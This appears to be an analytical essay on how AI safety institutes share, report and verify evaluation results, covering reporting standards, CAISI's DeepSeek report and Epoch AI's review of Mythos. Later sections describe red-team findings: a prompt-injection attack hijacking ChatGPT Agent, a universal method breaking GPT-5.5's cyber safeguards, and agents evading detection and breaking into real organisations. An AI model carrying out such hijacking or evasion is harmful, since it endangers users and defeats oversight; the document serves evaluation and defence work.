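*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes deciding what to share with the rest of the Network by asking whether the information contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The answers sort information into three groups. The last column of the table below adds what each group would contribute to checking a result.

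| Proposed treatment | Examples | Use to an institute that wants to check a result |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | It can run a similar test |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results for released models, preliminary research | It can rebuild the test and compare scores |
| Withhold from the Network for now | Unreleased models and their results, model weights, reports of break-ins at AI companies | It can check a finding before release |

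This scheme responds to real risks. Detailed methods for drawing out a dangerous ability would also be instructions for a criminal, and a company might stop cooperating if its unreleased results reached a competitor. But reproducibility depends mostly on the middle group, which Thurnherr leaves each country to decide on according to its own priorities. In the pilot, institutes that shared a benchmark and even the same worked examples still got different scores until they exchanged code and logs.

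Thurnherr also warns against sharing so much that nobody repeats anyone else's work, since a young science needs several teams to examine the same result. Shared software carries a similar risk. Singapore and South Korea reached a good compromise by sharing the scenarios and marking criteria and building the rest separately.

Thurnherr suggests sharing the most sensitive material with individual trusted allies. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States covers access to models, although the White House's intervention in September 2026 showed that such access can depend on politics. The agreement Britain and Australia announced in May 2026 is narrower. UK AISI describes it as collaborating on best practice and exchanging research findings, which would not by itself let Australia repeat a British test of an unreleased model.

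Institutes that can't exchange tasks could still compare conclusions. Two institutes could run their own secret cyber tests on the same five open-weight models and publish only how the models ranked and how far apart they were. If the rankings matched, that would be fairly strong evidence that both tests measured something real, because the tasks and software would differ. If they didn't, each institute would know to check its test for faults before using it on a model that nobody else could examine.

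## What is published and how outsiders check it

An institute can ask its partners in other countries for their code and logs, but outsiders who want to check a finding, such as university researchers or a company's security team, usually have only the published report. Few have tried, and one group that did had to read some of UK AISI's scores off its charts.

### The contents of a checkable report

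A report needs to give the exact version of the model, the access the testers had and whether the safeguards were on. It should include the tasks or a sample of them, and describe the scaffold, the computing budget and the number of runs. Readers also need the margin of error, a list of anything the testers left out, and any known faults. If one of these is missing, a second laboratory that gets a different score can't tell whether it has found an error or run a different test.

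In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned a similar list into a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. They also want testers to state how long they had to interpret the results before the model's release, and which results would have changed their conclusion. Stating those results makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing the score. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a poor test could still meet it if the testers described it fully.

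In May 2026 CAISI published a fairly thorough report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

| Item | What CAISI published | Enough for a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access | Public weights, run on cloud processors with the developer's recommended settings | Yes |
| Tasks | Nine named benchmarks, most of them public; no sample from PortBench, a private software test | Mostly |
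| Scaffold | The standard agent in Inspect | Yes |
| Budget | 500,000 or 1 million "weighted" tokens, depending on the benchmark | Yes |
| Number of runs | Not given | No |
| Uncertainty | 95% margins for overall ability, none for single benchmarks | Partly |
| Exclusions | Two benchmarks missing from the cost comparison, with reasons; a hacking score estimated from some of the tasks, without a reason | Partly |
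| Known faults | A warning that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', with likely causes | Yes |

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It calculated this from 16 benchmarks but gave scores for only nine, so readers can't reproduce the whole calculation. They can still interpret the overall scores, because an extra 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but with margins of error of 28 points for V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, readers can't conclude that GPT-5.4 mini is weaker than V4 Pro.

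The hacking score of 32% is the least satisfactory number in the report. CAISI used a statistical model to estimate it from a subset of the tasks, and readers can't tell how large the subset was or why CAISI left out the rest.

In its report on Zero Energy, UK AISI disclosed the run it excluded, the misconfigured router and the weakened Windows defences, although each of these made an impressive result look less clean. But only someone with a copy of the network could repeat the test. Thesis9 also notes that the institute can't put a precise figure on how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI stated their uncertainty but didn't say which of them ran which test.

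Testers should also report changes to a test. When CAISI measured Chinese propaganda in Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, NIST warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in the earlier DeepSeek report, because CAISI had added questions to the test.

### What the Network agreed in San Diego

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on several principles for reporting, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation, and set out the uncertainties behind any claim about the real world. They should make their main findings understandable to non-specialists.

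Separate descriptions are valuable because a combined score can hide one weak test among several good ones. The advice to use plain language is also sensible, but a simple headline can mislead. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the five months people spent building the network with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take it over. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

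The principles are not binding, and under them evaluations need only be repeatable "in principle", so an institute could follow them and still keep every task secret. The members did not settle how much evaluators should share or how flexible a report template should be. A template written for multiple-choice questions would have no obvious place to report a misconfigured router. One solution would be to require evaluators to report a short list of items, such as those in the table above, and let them decide the rest.

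The institutes also left open whether an evaluation needs a *risk model*, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. McCaslin and colleagues, who are independent researchers, had already proposed including one in every report. Some tests don't measure a risk, which is a fair reason not to require a risk model everywhere. But a report that warns of danger should have one, because otherwise readers have to guess how a score on practice tasks relates to an attack.

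### Openness and secrecy

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 paper from the Canadian institute and its host ministry, ISED, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default and decide deliberately what to withhold. At a minimum, it says, they should publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

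The institute wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be better. Because both models answered the same questions, publishing the result for each question would let readers compare the models one question at a time and detect a smaller difference than the two intervals suggest.

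Conflicts of interest are sometimes obvious without a formal disclosure. When NIST announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it quoted Howard Lutnick, the minister in charge of the centre, as saying that "American AI dominates". This gives readers a good reason to want the data behind the scores, though it does not make them wrong.

The Canadian institute would withhold dangerous datasets and attack methods, as well as test questions that could end up in a model's training data. Evaluators should still explain how they built and validated a secret dataset, and perhaps publish invented examples. Trusted governments could receive more detail, and developers could receive the full account of a weakness so that they can fix it.

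The risk of misuse justifies withholding a working method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, but not the number of runs or the margin of error, which are no use to an attacker. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators may also have to hold back a large proportion of a test to keep it out of training data. Evaluators can then use the hidden part to check whether a model has seen the public part. Suppose an evaluator publishes half of a 600-question test, and a later model gets 80% on the public half and 62% on the hidden half. If the halves were equally difficult, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the model has probably seen the public questions.

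Company confidentiality is also a valid reason to withhold some details. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. A company would be unlikely to share these if the institute planned to publish them. But an institute can report how many attacks got past a safeguard without revealing the safeguard's design.

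Secrecy makes mistakes last longer, even when there are good reasons for it. In the 2024 pilot, three institutes found the cause of a wrong mathematics score only after they exchanged code and logs. The harm is much greater when a government withholds whole reports, as the US government has since June 2026, or the testing framework itself.

Private reports to developers are the most common compromise. They get weaknesses fixed quickly, but the public has to trust the institute and the developer about what the report contained. The institute could reduce that problem by publishing a summary once the developer has fixed the weaknesses.

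Another option is to publish results but keep the tasks sealed. In October 2026 Scale AI released results from DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISSI. The test has 600 questions that could serve good or bad ends, and Scale keeps the data inaccessible to models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that roughly 30 leading models averaged about 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. Outsiders can compare the models' scores but cannot judge whether the questions are good.

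A cleared outside reviewer could make that judgement. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers who must keep details secret show them to an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and include its statement in their report. An institute can't be the independent reviewer of its own secret tests, so it would need someone else, perhaps a partner institute or a university scientist with a security clearance, to read the questions and a sample of transcripts and publish a signed opinion. This would cost far less than repeating the test. A reviewer could catch an ambiguous question or a faulty grader, but would probably miss an error in how the testers had set up the machines, which usually shows only when someone reruns the test.

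### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview has probably had more outside scrutiny than any other model an institute has tested. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on the model's hacking ability. It separates two skills that news reports often merge, *vulnerability discovery* (finding a weakness in software) and *exploit development* (turning a known weakness into a working attack).

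For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Even a three-month lead for Mythos Preview would be a real jump, which supports UK AISI's finding in April that the model was a step up.

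The support is only partly independent, because the fifteen benchmarks included UK AISI's own hacking exercises and simulated networks. Much of the jump came from a benchmark built by Anthropic, the institute's simulated networks, and the public benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The public benchmarks are the more useful check because neither the institute nor the developer designed them.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its practical advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Across 21 organisations, including some that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations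 may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them affects how people read UK AISI's results. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarised the institute's test of GPT-5.5 as a test of finding vulnerabilities. The institute's exercises require a model to do both, so a score on them can't show which skill improved.

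Epoch AI also found that people had compared GPT-5.5 with two different versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In UK AISI's first report, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also completed it in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. UK AISI's first report seems to describe the early version. If so, the public results for a month were for a weaker model than the one the partners were already using.

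The review also shows how small omissions make outside checks harder. Epoch AI read many of UK AISI's scores off published charts, which is less precise than using a table of numbers. It had to leave out the later version's result on Cooling Tower because UK AISI had published the number of completed attacks but not the average number of steps. A data file with one line per run would have solved both problems without revealing how to carry out an attack.

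### Other outside evidence

The other checks on institutes' findings are few and less direct. To confirm that it had set up DeepSeek's V4 Pro correctly, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own figures for the model on a set of difficult science questions. Even so, DeepSeek's results put the model roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of benchmarks, since DeepSeek picked the ones it reported. CAISI says it committed to its own set before seeing the results, but outsiders could confirm this only if it had published a dated plan. UK AISI's estimate for hacking alone, four to seven months, is between the two.

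Irregular's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model failed against fully hardened targets, also measured how well it could evade detection, which Zero Energy could not measure. The model succeeded in only 52% of tasks that required evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that alert defenders would still have a reasonable chance of catching it.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra. UK AISI's Zero Energy results agree with the rating OpenAI later gave the model. A developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its own product, though publicity could be a motive, so the agreement gives AISI's results some support.

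Later events have also provided some evidence about the institutes' findings. In April UK AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic then broke into real organisations during the summer. Those incidents support the general warning that success in simulations reflects an ability to do real damage, but they don't confirm any particular score, because nobody counted the real systems that agents tried and failed to enter.

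In none of these cases did someone outside government rerun an institute's own test on the same model and compare the scores.

### What changed after audits

The best-documented changes are repairs to safeguards. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not use the flaws. It then combined them with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

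UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May to August 2025 to work on protections against biological misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of the classifiers that detect harmful requests. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Developing an attack that worked on every harmful request now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

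Fixes also need to be retested. In 2026 UK AISI's testers broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with a single method that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, so readers don't know whether the updates worked. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against attacks found in earlier testing, which should at least stop old weaknesses from returning unnoticed.

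Audits are harder to link to release decisions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking requests after UK AISI had tested an early version. The company might have added them anyway, given its own "Critical" rating.

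Governments have delayed releases too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared the model in July after technical testing and talks with the company. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so outsiders had no official report to help them judge whether the delay was justified.

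Audits can also prompt action by people who do not build models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A company can act on that advice without waiting for OpenAI to change anything, but it needs enough detail to know whether its own network resembles the one in the test.
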